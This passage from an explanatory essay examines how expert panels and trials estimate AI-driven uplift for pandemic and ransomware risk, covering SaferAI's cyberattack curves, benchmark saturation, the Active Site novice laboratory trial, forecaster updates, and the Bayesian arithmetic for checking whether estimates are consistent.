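OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, uses a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from one incident. OpenAI (2026) says the older policy remains the foundation. Righetti's formula leaves out releases that kill a few hundred people and then die out, so a panel applying the lower threshold would have to count those too.

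The British government's register of national risks suits his estimates better because it rates likelihood and impact separately. The Cabinet Office's *Smaller scale CBRN attacks* lists the likelihood bands as below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. Righetti's estimate moves from the lowest band to just inside the third. The experts' median starts on the border of the second band and stays within it. Righetti's full range under the main condition, from 0.15% to 12.75%, spans four of the five bands, so placing the result on the register's grid makes it look more certain than it is.

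The register also covers risks to the United Kingdom, while he counts deaths worldwide. In an earlier edition, according to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security compared to that of chemical weapons*, a catastrophic risk meant more than 1,000 deaths and tens of billions of pounds in damage. The UK has a little under 1% of the world's population. If deaths were spread evenly, an epidemic that killed 2.5 million people worldwide would kill about 21,000 in the UK, and one that killed 10,000 would kill fewer than 100 there.

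The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) puts a pandemic at 5–25%, far above any of the medians for lone attackers. Righetti argues that the risk justifies action but not overreaction, since preventing tens of thousands of expected deaths a year has to compete with other public health priorities. He recommends targeted safeguards, which he compares to requiring seat belts instead of banning cars. His case for restraint would be weaker if he used means instead of medians. The main condition alone would then bring expected deaths to around 58,000 a year, more than his median for the scenario that also includes virus discovery.

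## Asking for a curve: cyberattack success and the hardest task a model can solve

The epidemic survey and Righetti's study each asked about a short list of evaluation results, so their answers are hard to apply to a model whose result falls between or beyond those listed. In the 2025 cyberattack pilot, SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, tried to avoid this problem by drawing a curve through experts' answers about increasingly capable models.

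### One stage of an attack

In the pilot's scenario, a criminal group sends targeted emails to a large American company in the S&P 500 to get into its systems. The group then installs malware, takes control of more of the network, and steals data or money or demands a ransom. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues divided the risk into the number of such groups, their attempts per year, the chance of success at each of three stages, and the damage. They asked only about the middle stage, creating and deploying the malware, because it depends on coding skill, which several benchmarks measure.

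The baseline 25% chance of success for a group without AI came from professional forecasters in another study, and the experts saw it before they answered. Their answers are therefore best read as increases from 25%, and some were tiny, such as from 25% to 25.1%. Even a perfect model could only quadruple the risk through this stage, because the chance of success can't exceed 100%.

The hacking tasks came from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 puzzles taken from competitions in which teams race to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. The organisers chose five that involved attack more than defence, had some connection to malware, and ranged from easy to hard. They left out four puzzles with longer solve times, including one that took the fastest team 24 hours, as less relevant to malware. The published answers are complete for five experts, three in one discussion group and two in the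 other. Their final estimates averaged as follows:

| Hardest task the model can solve | First solve time | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% | 27% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 27.5% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
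| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

The pilot's main result was a 30–35% chance of success with the models of that time, and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. In government tests from December 2024, OpenAI's o1 reliably solved most puzzles with solve times of up to 32 minutes and few beyond that. A straight line between the first two rows of the table gives about 33% at 32 minutes, which is within the pilot's 30–35% range. If nothing else about the attack changed, raising the chance of success from 25% to the 58% in the last row would multiply the yearly damage by 2.3.

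The five final answers for Frog WAF were 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%, all outside the range of 40–65%. The average falls between a low group and a high group, so someone who reads that experts "estimate 40–65%" will picture a moderate view that nobody on the panel held about that task.

### Fitting the curve

The organisers used a Bayesian method to turn the answers into a curve. A computer tries a very large number of possible curves and keeps each one in proportion to how plausible it is given the answers. The line on the chart is the average of the kept curves, and the uncertainty band shows their spread. With so few answers, this is safer than drawing a line through every average, which would treat chance variation, such as the small dip at Unbreakable, as real.

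The method also gives less weight to a task when the experts disagree about it. Under the usual rule, a task's weight is one divided by the variance of the answers. The final answers had a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points for the easiest task and 18.6 for the hardest, so the easiest would count about 180 times as much. The curve is therefore well constrained where a model hardly helps but very uncertain where it might help a great deal, which is the part an official needs. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues present the curve as an illustration of the general trend and warn against reading precise values from it.

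Solve time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, because some puzzles are merely tedious and others depend on a small piece of specialised knowledge. The experts' averages suggest that they were reacting to the kind of puzzle as well as its length. Tripling the solve time from 42 to 123 minutes added nothing, while going from 244 to 330 minutes added ten points. (Some participants also felt a pull to raise their answer each time, because the tasks came in order of difficulty.)

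### Two readings of the same puzzles

Group A, which pictured gangs with little technical skill, thought the harder puzzles came close to the complications of real malware. Group B replied that a puzzle is one isolated problem, while a real attack involves many messy problems that affect each other, so a model might be excellent at puzzles and still be of little use to a gang.

The written reasons show that both groups found the puzzles hard. One member of Group A, who gave 60% for Just Another Pickle Jail, called it "very impressive to me even if I personally don't understand exactly what's going on". Another gave 70% for Frog WAF but suspected this was too high, because the puzzle used a programming language the expert was bad at. A member of Group B said four hours would not have been enough to solve Just Another Pickle Jail, but went no higher than 35%, reasoning that building useful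 tools around a language model is still difficult. By the last task, the same person had concluded from the discussion that a puzzle's difficulty mattered less than how closely it resembled a real network.

The groups already differed in their first answers on Network Tools, which the experts gave before discussing that task. All four answers in Group A were 35% or more, and all three in Group B were 30% or less. If discussing the first task had not changed anyone's view, there was a 1 in 35 chance that the three lowest answers would all come from Group B. It is more likely that the discussion had already pulled each group towards a shared view, but two of the seven experts had misread the question, which makes the pattern harder to interpret.

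Murray, Papadatos and colleagues call the distance between an evaluation result and its real-world meaning the inference gap, and in the pilot it was very large. The two groups' averages for Frog WAF differ by 34 percentage points, while the average of all five experts rises by 31 points from the easiest task to the hardest. The estimate therefore depends about as much on which group one believes as on whether a model can solve a seven-minute puzzle or a five-hour one.

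More puzzles would not narrow this gap, because everyone was already assuming the same result. The organisers recommend tests closer to real use, such as uplift trials, and combinations of tests with independent weaknesses. They also suggest studying why experts disagree about what a test shows. That may be the easiest place to start, since researchers could test Group B's main claim by giving long, messy projects to models with very different Cybench scores and seeing whether the high scorers do much better.

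The organisers propose treating Group B's answers as a conservative lower bound. That gives too much credit to an average of two people who had been talking to each other. Someone who thought that puzzles provide no evidence about real attacks would have stayed at 25%.

### From one stage to a whole attack

In December 2025, SaferAI published the longer cyberattack study. It covered one type of attack, in which a gang of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees, copies its files, encrypts them and demands a ransom. Murray, Quarks and colleagues had nine experts estimate ten risk factors at five levels of AI ability. Six were the chances of success at particular stages, such as getting in, moving through the network and extracting a payment. The other four were the number of gangs, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the size of the ransom and the victim's recovery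 costs.

Cybench defined the levels for five of the factors, and *BountyBench* (2025) defined them for the rest. BountyBench uses real software flaws that people had been rewarded for reporting. It has separate tests for finding, exploiting and repairing a flaw, and SaferAI used the test for finding flaws because it is the hardest. BountyBench has no solve times, so the team had a language model rank the tasks by difficulty and asked a cybersecurity expert to check part of the ranking.

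The estimates go into a Bayesian network, a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to whatever depends on it. Arrows run from the benchmark results to the risk factors, and from each stage of the attack to the next. Each stage has a chance of success given that the stage before it has succeeded. This figure comes from the experts or, for stages that rarely fail even without AI, from the baseline. If B is the benchmark result and S₁ to Sₙ are the stages, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is

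P(S₁|B) × P(S₂|S₁, B) × … × P(Sₙ|Sₙ₋₁, B).

The yearly loss is this success rate multiplied by the number of gangs, the yearly attempts per gang and the damage per successful attack. In the baseline without AI, 10 gangs each make 200 attempts a year and 6.4% succeed, which gives 128 successful attacks. At about $0.8 million each, they cost $102 million a year.

Small improvements compound in such a model. Suppose AI raises the chance of success by a tenth at each of five stages, and raises the number of gangs, the attempts per gang and the damage per successful attack by a fifth each. The yearly loss is then 1.1⁵ × 1.2³ ≈ 2.8 times as high. Small errors in the estimates compound in the same way if the experts all err in the same direction.

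In the comments on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's introduction to the work, one reader argued that experts should estimate the total damage directly, because the network leaves out how people react. For instance, profitable attacks attract more attackers, and companies spend more on defence as their losses grow. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier to think about and agree on. The reader thought easier agreement was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree on every narrow question but still disagree about the total, some of them must reject the organisers' model, and the network hides this.

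SaferAI accepted that its model treats the factors as independent, and said it did not know whether the gain from narrower questions remains once the factors are multiplied together. It hopes to ask both kinds of question and compare the answers, as Righetti did for epidemics. Reactions could matter more than any single stage, as the reader says, but a direct estimate includes them only if the respondent happens to think of them, and nobody can tell from the number whether she did.

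### Where the nine experts disagreed

The experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of gangs, than for probabilities. The spread for quantities also grew as the assumed task became harder. The paper's summary implies that the spread grew for all the estimates, but the detailed findings show no such growth for probabilities.

A probability can't exceed 100%, which limits how far apart experts' estimates can be. In the baseline, gangs that reach the encryption stage succeed at it 80% of the time, so AI can raise that figure by at most a quarter. The number of gangs has no such limit, so one expert could expect 12 and another 100. But the limit only keeps estimates close together when the baseline is already high. In the pilot, the experts started from 25%, and their probability estimates spread far apart as the tasks became harder.

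The experts also had different ideas about what limits the number of gangs and how many attacks each one attempts. Some said the main obstacle to joining a ransomware operation isn't technical. For example, LockBit, once one of the largest operations, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought a good model would let newcomers work without a partner. A model could also let a gang attempt more attacks by taking over the slow technical work, but a gang that attacks more often is more likely to attract the police.

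Some of the experts' strongest disagreement was about extortion. They had to judge how much better a gang would be at getting paid if its model could solve a certain Cybench puzzle, and many found it hard to connect the two. Some argued that models good at coding used to be good at most other things, including persuasion, but that newer training methods have weakened the link. The inference gap here is so wide that a precise benchmark score adds almost nothing. The researchers concede that neither benchmark suits this stage, or the stage of moving through the network, and that the size of a ransom probably has little to do with either benchmark.

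The curves also differed in shape. The estimates for getting into a network stayed flat over the easier tasks, jumped, and levelled off again, while those for the next stage rose more steadily. Each curve has only five points, so when the estimates jump between two tasks, it is unclear whether a model that falls between them belongs before or after the jump. The estimates rose more steeply for factors tied to BountyBench than for those tied to Cybench. This may be because BountyBench is more relevant to real attacks, or only because the five tasks chosen from it cover a wider range of difficulty.

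Two answers stood out. One expert's estimate for a factor with AI was only a third of the baseline without AI, and the researchers suspect that this expert overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate at all five levels of ability, which would be sensible for some factors, even though it looks careless. For example, an expert who thinks that ransoms depend on what the victim can afford has no reason to raise the estimate when the model can solve a harder task.

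Experts whose estimates were further from the group's average tended to give somewhat wider ranges, but the modest average correlation of 0.38 may overstate this tendency. If the calculation pooled dollar amounts with probabilities, the distances and the ranges would both be large for dollar amounts and small for probabilities, which would produce a correlation even if experts far from the average were no less confident than the others. A high correlation also wouldn't show that the estimates were accurate, since the whole group could be wrong.

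### Placing a real model on the curve

Real models' successes follow the order of difficulty less closely than those of the models the experts assumed, which solve every task up to a certain level and mostly fail beyond it. In 2025, the best agent on BountyBench's flaw-finding tasks was OpenAI's o3 running in the company's Codex software. It succeeded on five of them (12.5%), with up to three attempts at each. In SaferAI's ranking from easiest to hardest, those five were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41.

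To place this agent on the curve, the researchers added up the five ranks, which gave 113. They then added ranks starting from the easiest task, stopping before the total passed 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, though it had solved only two of them. The method gives fair credit for the hard tasks, but the experts had never judged an agent with such a mixed record.

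The human experts had not rated task 14, so the researchers used librechat, a rated task they describe as number 13. Their table lists it as number 16, above the agent's supposed limit. If the table is right, under their rule they should have used the next rated task down, number 3. Because so few tasks are rated, a small error can move a model a whole level along the curve.

Rounding has a similar effect on Cybench. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about half of the puzzles, some of which had taken the fastest human team more than 40 minutes. But of the puzzles the human experts had rated, the hardest one the model could solve was an 11-minute puzzle, so the researchers used the experts' estimates for that one.

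### When models can solve every task

Cybench soon became easy for leading models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 20% in early 2025, and Sonnet 4.5 scored 55% later that year on a slightly smaller set of puzzles. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved all 35 puzzles it was given in each of ten trials, and that Claude Opus 4.6 also had a perfect score. The company described the benchmark as "no longer sufficiently informative" about the best models. The method used by Murray, Barrett and colleagues requires the leading models to score well below the maximum. Cybench stopped meeting that condition within about four months of the December study.

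Scores for 2026 models are harder to estimate on BountyBench because the database entry in Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* covers ten agents, the same number that the original study tested. The old top score of 12.5% is probably far too low for the newer models. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview can find previously unknown flaws in real software with very little human help, which is close to what the benchmark's hardest test measures.

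On the pilot's curve, a model that solves every puzzle is at the right-hand end, where the average estimate is 58%. The experts were picturing a model that could solve Frog WAF but nothing harder. For a model that solves Frog WAF easily, 58% is better treated as a minimum, and we can't tell from the curve how much higher the estimate should be. Even that minimum depends on Group A being at least partly right about what puzzles show. It also depends on the score reflecting the model's ability, which it may not do if the model saw solutions to these public puzzles in training.

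Once models reach the end of a curve, it also can't distinguish between them, even if they differ a great deal. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview have the same score on Cybench, but on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known flaws in open-source software, Opus 4.6 scored 0.67 and Mythos Preview 0.83. The difference was larger still when Anthropic had models turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 managed this twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did it reliably in a later version of the test, which left out some of the browser's defences. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* gives a similar explanation for why many people thought OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview. Several of the benchmarks these people used were nearly exhausted, which hid how much better the released version of Mythos Preview was at developing attacks.

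SaferAI plans to make its test harder by adding cyber ranges and records of real incidents. Cyber ranges are simulated company networks where a model has to carry out a long attack from beginning to end. They should narrow the inference gap, because they include some of the complications that Group B found missing from puzzles. But Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the ranges that the UK's AI Security Institute used. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had also saturated the institute's tests of how long a task a model can complete. Some ranges were still hard in April 2026, when Mythos Preview failed on one that simulated industrial equipment.

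Every new test also needs new estimates, because the experts' answers apply only to the tasks they were shown. The main advantage of a curve was that the panel wouldn't have to reconvene for each model. Much of that advantage is lost if a panel needs a month to produce a curve and models can solve the hardest task on it four months later.

Organisers can make a curve last longer by including levels that no current test reaches. An expert can estimate the risk from a model that breaks into a well-defended network of 1,000 computers without help, even if nobody has built a test for this. Experts will interpret this description in more varied ways because it is less exact than a benchmark task, but it will still be useful after a model solves the hardest task in the benchmark. When a new benchmark replaces an old one, the same experts should rate a few tasks from each. If they give similar estimates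 for the hardest old task and one of the easier new ones, the organisers can join the two curves there and keep using the earlier answers.

The old curve is also a prediction that could in principle be tested, because models that solve the hardest puzzles now exist. In the pilot, the average expert expected criminals with full access to such a model to succeed at the malware stage more than twice as often as criminals without AI. Measuring a success rate is difficult because it requires a count of failures. Murray, Quarks and colleagues found that attackers reveal little about their failed attempts and that victims can report only the attacks they notice.

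## Checking forecasts against a real result: the laboratory trial with novices

The organisers of a laboratory trial can count every failure, whereas criminals rarely report their failed attacks. In the summer of 2025, Active Site tested how much language models help novices with laboratory work. Before the results were available, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them and to estimate the risk of a human-caused outbreak. Three months later, it showed the same people the results and asked about the risk again.

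### How the trial worked

Active Site recruited 153 people from the Boston area for the trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). None had more than two weeks of practice in the laboratory methods involved. Four in five were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, for a total of 156 hours.

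The trial randomly assigned 76 people to a group that had only the internet and 77 to a group that could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers. Before being assigned, everyone took a four-hour course on using language models, so that the model group would not fail simply because its members had never used one.

The three core tasks were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. They represent the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, though participants worked only with a harmless virus. The other two tasks were micropipetting, as a warm-up, and RNA quantification. The organisers explained what each task should achieve and left participants to work out the method, materials and equipment. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

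Active Site had announced in advance that its main measure would be the share of people who completed all three core tasks. The 25 participants who dropped out or missed too many sessions counted as failures. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also gives the success rates for each task:

| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| **All three core tasks** | **6.6% (5 of 76)** | **5.2% (4 of 77)** |
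| Cell culture | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, although cell culture came close. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference. People with models also finished that task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the model group did better on every step except completing the cloning task.

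### What nine successes can show

The model group's success rate on the main measure was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Models might therefore have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The interval is wide because only nine people succeeded.

Active Site had expected more people to succeed: 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group. With 75 people per group, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If the models had raised the success rate to 12%, the trial would probably have missed the effect.

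The plan was also wrong about where models would help. It assumed they would raise success by 27 percentage points in cloning and by only five in cell culture. In the trial, the model group gained most in cell culture, by 14 points, and fell behind only in cloning.

A few participants could have changed the trial's main result. The percentages imply that about 14 people in the model group and nine in the internet group produced the virus. But only four of the 14 also completed the other two core tasks, while five of the nine did. If three more of the 14 had done so, the model group would have led by seven to five, and the trial would have reported an increase of more than a third.

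A standard calculation puts the true difference between the groups' success rates somewhere between ten percentage points in favour of the internet alone and seven in favour of models. This excludes the ten-point increase that Righetti asked his reviewers to assume, though he was asking about influenza and a three-month trial. It doesn't exclude a doubling of a low success rate, which could add only a few points but would double the number of novices able to do the work.

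After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues analysed all five tasks together and estimated that models make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit is the same as before by coincidence.) For the three core tasks together, the same method gave 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. Active Site quotes this second range in its public summary, so accurate accounts of the trial can give different figures. The ranges are narrower because the method uses results on the easier tasks to inform the estimate for the harder ones. That is reasonable if models help about equally with every task, but the results for cell culture and cloning suggest they may not.

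A trial that couldn't have detected an effect doesn't show that there was none. The AI company Reflection ran a small planning exercise, with no laboratory work, to compare its Beam model with a competitor's. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) mentions the small sample and a significant outlier, and concludes from them that neither model gives novices material help. They don't support that conclusion. Active Site's trial was far larger, yet its organisers claim only that it gives some confidence that the effect was not large.

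### What the forecasters expected

The institute's panel consisted of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They predicted the share of each group that would complete all three core tasks:

| | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Internet and models | 27% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest, but their medians were also too high for both groups.

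Chance could explain the error for the internet group. If the true success rate was 12%, a group of 76 would have five or fewer successes about 9% of the time. The error for the model group is too large to be due to chance, because if the true rate was 27%, the probability of four or fewer successes among 77 people would be less than one in a million.

The panel's medians implied that models would make success 2.25 times as likely, which is just inside the trial's interval. So the forecasters may have been right about how much models multiply the chance of success, even though they were clearly wrong about how many novices with models would succeed. Hong and colleagues note that forecasters of social science experiments also tend to expect larger effects than the experiments find.

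Righetti, who helped run the trial, argues in a post for the AI evaluation nonprofit METR (2026) that the trial was useful partly because its result was surprising. Experts had also disagreed about how many novices could do such work without AI, and the internet group's 6.6% gives them a common starting point. But that figure applies only to novices who already have a laboratory and the materials, and who do the tasks separately instead of as one project.

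### How much the result changed the risk estimate

Of the original 77 respondents, 65 answered the second survey. By then they had seen each other's forecasts and the trial's result, which showed that models had helped much less than most of them expected. The survey again asked for the probability of a large outbreak in 2028, whether from an attack or an accident. Of the 65 respondents, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

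The shift is unlikely to be due to chance. If respondents who changed their answers had been equally likely to raise or lower them, there would have been only a 0.3% chance of at least 26 of the 35 lowering them. But respondents had also seen the other forecasts, and three months had passed, which may also have affected their answers. The institute could have isolated the effect of the trial result by asking some respondents again without telling them about it.

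A fall of only a third can be reasonable even after such a large surprise, because the question covers many outbreaks that have nothing to do with novices. This could also explain why nearly half the respondents didn't change their estimates at all. Suppose a respondent's 0.3% consists of 0.1 percentage points for accidents, 0.1 for states and trained scientists, and 0.1 for novices with AI. If she halves her estimate of the risk from novices after seeing the trial, her total falls to 0.25%, which she might round back to 0.3%. The panel's other answers fit this explanation. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, respondents cut their forecasts of novices' ability to make a virus by much more than they cut their estimates of outbreak risk.

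Raising the estimate could also be reasonable. Someone who had thought that almost no novice could complete the tasks with only the internet learned that one in 15 did. For that person, the trial was reassuring about models, but it also showed that novices were more capable without them than expected.

In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range. The estimates were much closer together in the second survey, and the institute suggests that the new information built consensus. Some of that agreement may have come from the trial, and the rest from respondents moving towards the forecasts they had been shown.

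### If a later trial finds more

The institute's respondents also estimated the outbreak risk for several possible results of a repeat in 2026 with newer models:

| Success at the core tasks in the imagined trial | Median outbreak risk |
|---|---|
| Only about 5% succeed | 0.3% |
| 25% of the model group and 5% of the internet group | 0.7% |
| 50% succeed | 1.3% |

The risk rises with the success rate, but less steeply, since an attacker needs more than laboratory skill.

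The starting point for these increases is not entirely clear, because the institute reports conflicting baselines. In the first survey, the median was 0.3% both for all 77 respondents and for the 65 who later returned. After the result, the median for those 65 was 0.2%. In a footnote, however, the institute contrasts the returning respondents' 0.3% with a figure of 0.2% for the full 77, taken from its chart of the imagined trials. The chart's figure may answer a different question, such as the risk if a later trial again finds little uplift, but the institute puts that risk at 0.3% in its summary.

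The rise to 0.7% is 2.3-fold from 0.3%, which the institute describes as twofold, and 3.5-fold from 0.2%. Until the institute publishes the individual answers, it is safest to use the percentages themselves and treat the multiples as rough.

### Did people react as they had said they would?

The conclusions respondents said they would draw from a low result in the imagined trials look consistent, on the medians, with those they drew from a real one. Their median estimate of the risk if a repeat found no large uplift was 0.2% or 0.3%, depending on which of the institute's figures one uses. After they had seen a real trial with that outcome, their median estimate was 0.2%.

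The comparison is imperfect because the imagined trial used 2026 models and the real one used models from mid-2025. A finding that the newer models didn't help would have been more reassuring about 2028, so respondents should have lowered their estimates more for the imagined result than for the real one. The medians can also match even when individual respondents' estimates differ.

Checking whether the first-round estimates are consistent with each other is a harder test. The median respondent expected about a quarter of the model group to succeed in 2025. Someone who expected this result, and put the risk at 0.7% if it happened, should have given a baseline risk of about 0.7%, not 0.3%. After learning that only 5% had succeeded, they should have cut that estimate by more than half.

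There are two likely explanations. The institute asked about imagined trials in both rounds, so the 0.7% could come from either. If it comes from the second, there is no conflict, because by then respondents expected few novices to succeed. If it comes from the first, many respondents probably gave their baseline without thinking about the trial, and linked the two only when they had to in order to answer the question. Organisers can check for this by showing each respondent her forecast of the trial next to her baseline and conditional estimates, and asking whether she wants to change any of them.

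### Why the models helped so little

The trial's result contrasts sharply with novices' results on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the Scale AI study mentioned earlier, gave novices written and programming problems in biology. Those with models from about the same period as the trial's were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The lower end of that interval is about the same as the upper end of the interval in Active Site's trial.

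A common explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and watching. Some of the participants' reports support this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between weeks two and eight, participants with access to models came to see them as less helpful, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped them.

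But cell culture depends heavily on practical skill, and models seemed to help most with that task. The way participants used the models may also have limited their results. For instance, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, though a photograph is often the easiest way to show what has gone wrong. More practice with the models might not have helped, since people who used them more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

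The best evidence that tacit knowledge isn't the whole explanation comes from the participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, examined a part of the cloning task that needs no manual skill, in which participants chose the right materials from a set. The original analysis recorded that 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials had requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to complete the task, so most seemed to have failed at the lab bench.

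Many of the 56, however, had requested both correct and incorrect materials. When Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks, they found that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong materials in their last attempt and four more had used the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded at the bench, and 12 of them (41%) did. The models had often given wrong advice, and they did worst when participants worded their questions badly. The reanalysis also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

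If 2026 models had guided all 60 people to the right materials and method, and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the cloning task instead of 12. This calculation is optimistic, because the people who chose correctly in 2025 were probably more able than the others. It still shows that the reason for a null result matters, because better models can fix failures caused by bad advice much sooner than failures caused by poor manual skill.

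### Forecasts for 2026 and 2030

After seeing the 2025 result, the panel expected slow progress. Its median forecast was that 7% of the model group would complete the core tasks in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5% for 2026 and from 8% to 15% for 2030. A result of 25% or 50% would therefore be far above what most respondents expected, even for 2030.

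These forecasts may be too low. Respondents made them before the reanalysis appeared, so they could not know how many of the failures came from mistakes that newer models would stop making. They may also have relied too heavily on the result they had just seen. Respondents in the first epidemic survey had also underestimated models, expecting one to match a team of virologists years later than one did. But optimism about models had just led the panel to overestimate the trial's result fivefold, so its caution was understandable.

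No published trial seems to have tested the 2026 forecast by early December of that year. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (July 2026) compares earlier studies of uplift. Besides Active Site's trial, its table gives the number of participants for only two laboratory trials, which had eight and ten. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) still relies on Active Site's trial for randomised evidence on laboratory work. Active Site has said it will repeat the trial, and Reflection reported in November that it was in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

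Repeating the trial takes time and people more than money. Righetti puts the cost of the first one at $1.9 million, between his figures for two leading biology benchmarks. But four people worked on it for over a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. In his post for METR, he proposes running a trial about every six months that tests several models together, and using benchmarks for the models released in between. He accepts that this works only if a company can still tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it can't do once it has published the weights.

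Even repeating the trial soon would provide little evidence about whether the panel's forecasts were right. If the true success rate in 2026 is 7%, a model group of 77 people could easily produce between two and nine successes, or 3% to 12%. A trial of that size could barely distinguish the forecast for 2026 from the forecast for 2030. The organisers would need about 420 people in the model group to distinguish a true rate of 7% from one of 11% with the 90% power that Active Site originally aimed for.

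They could learn more from a trial of the original size by also asking forecasters about tasks and steps at which around half of participants succeed. Active Site found differences easier to detect on these, though success at one step is weaker evidence that someone could make a virus. A large increase would show up on the main measure anyway. If 25% of the model group succeeded, that would be about 19 people instead of four, and the panel has already said how it would interpret that result.

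## Calculating how far a result moves the estimate

The laboratory trial lowered one panel's median estimate of outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.2%. The VCT condition raised another panel's from 0.3% to 1.5%, and some cyberattack experts raised their estimates from 25% to 65% or more. With a little arithmetic, a reader can check which of these changes is the largest and whether a single respondent's numbers are compatible with each other.

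### From percentages to odds

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A risk of 0.3% means odds of 0.003 / 0.997, or about 1 to 332, and a risk of 1.5% means odds of about 1 to 66. The odds have gone up by a factor of 5.06. Bayes' theorem gives this factor a meaning. If H is the epidemic and E the evaluation result, then

P(H|E) / P(not H|E) = P(H) / P(not H) × P(E|H) / P(E|not H).

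The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the result if the epidemic will happen divided by its probability if it won't. A respondent whose estimate rises from 0.3% to 1.5% is therefore committed to thinking that an early pass on the VCT is about five times as likely in a future with an epidemic in 2028 as in a future without one.

Hardly anyone thinks about the question this way, so it is a useful check. Suppose she gave the model a 10% chance of passing by early 2026, and imagine 100,000 futures. An epidemic happens in 300 of them. The model passes in 10,000, and 150 of those have an epidemic. The model therefore passes early in half of the futures with an epidemic and in about 9.9% of the futures without one.

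If 150 of the 300 epidemics are accidents that have nothing to do with AI, only about 15 of those accidents will fall in futures where the model passed early. The other 135 epidemics in those futures would have to be deliberate, which is nine in ten of all deliberate epidemics. A respondent who finds this share too high should lower her 1.5%.

### Checking one respondent's numbers

Statisticians call the weighted average behind a baseline the law of total probability:

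P(H) = P(E) × P(H|E) + P(not E) × P(H|not E).

The last term can't be negative, so P(E) can't be more than P(H) / P(H|E). With a baseline of 0.3% and a conditional estimate of 1.5%, the chance of the result can't be more than 20%. Below that limit, the formula gives the risk she must expect if the model does not pass:

| Chance that the model passes | Risk if it passes | Risk if it doesn't | Ratio of the two |
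|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5% | 0.24% | 6 |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.17% | 9 |
| 15% | 1.5% | 0.09% | 17 |
| 20% | 1.5% | 0% | – |

If she gave the model a 20% chance of passing, she would have to believe that nobody could cause an epidemic in 2028 unless a model had passed the test by early 2026. The realistic limit is lower. If she thinks accidents and state programmes alone keep the risk at 0.15% or more, whatever AI can do, she can give the model at most an 11% chance of passing.

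Most respondents in the epidemic study expected the result only after 2030, so a chance of 10% or less for early 2026 would fit their other answers. But their low baseline then depended on a forecast about AI that turned out to be wrong. Suppose someone knew how well existing models did on the VCT and gave a 60% chance of a pass. With the same conditional estimate of 1.5%, her baseline would have had to be at least 0.9% (60% of 1.5%) instead of 0.3%, even if she agreed with the others about viruses and terrorists.

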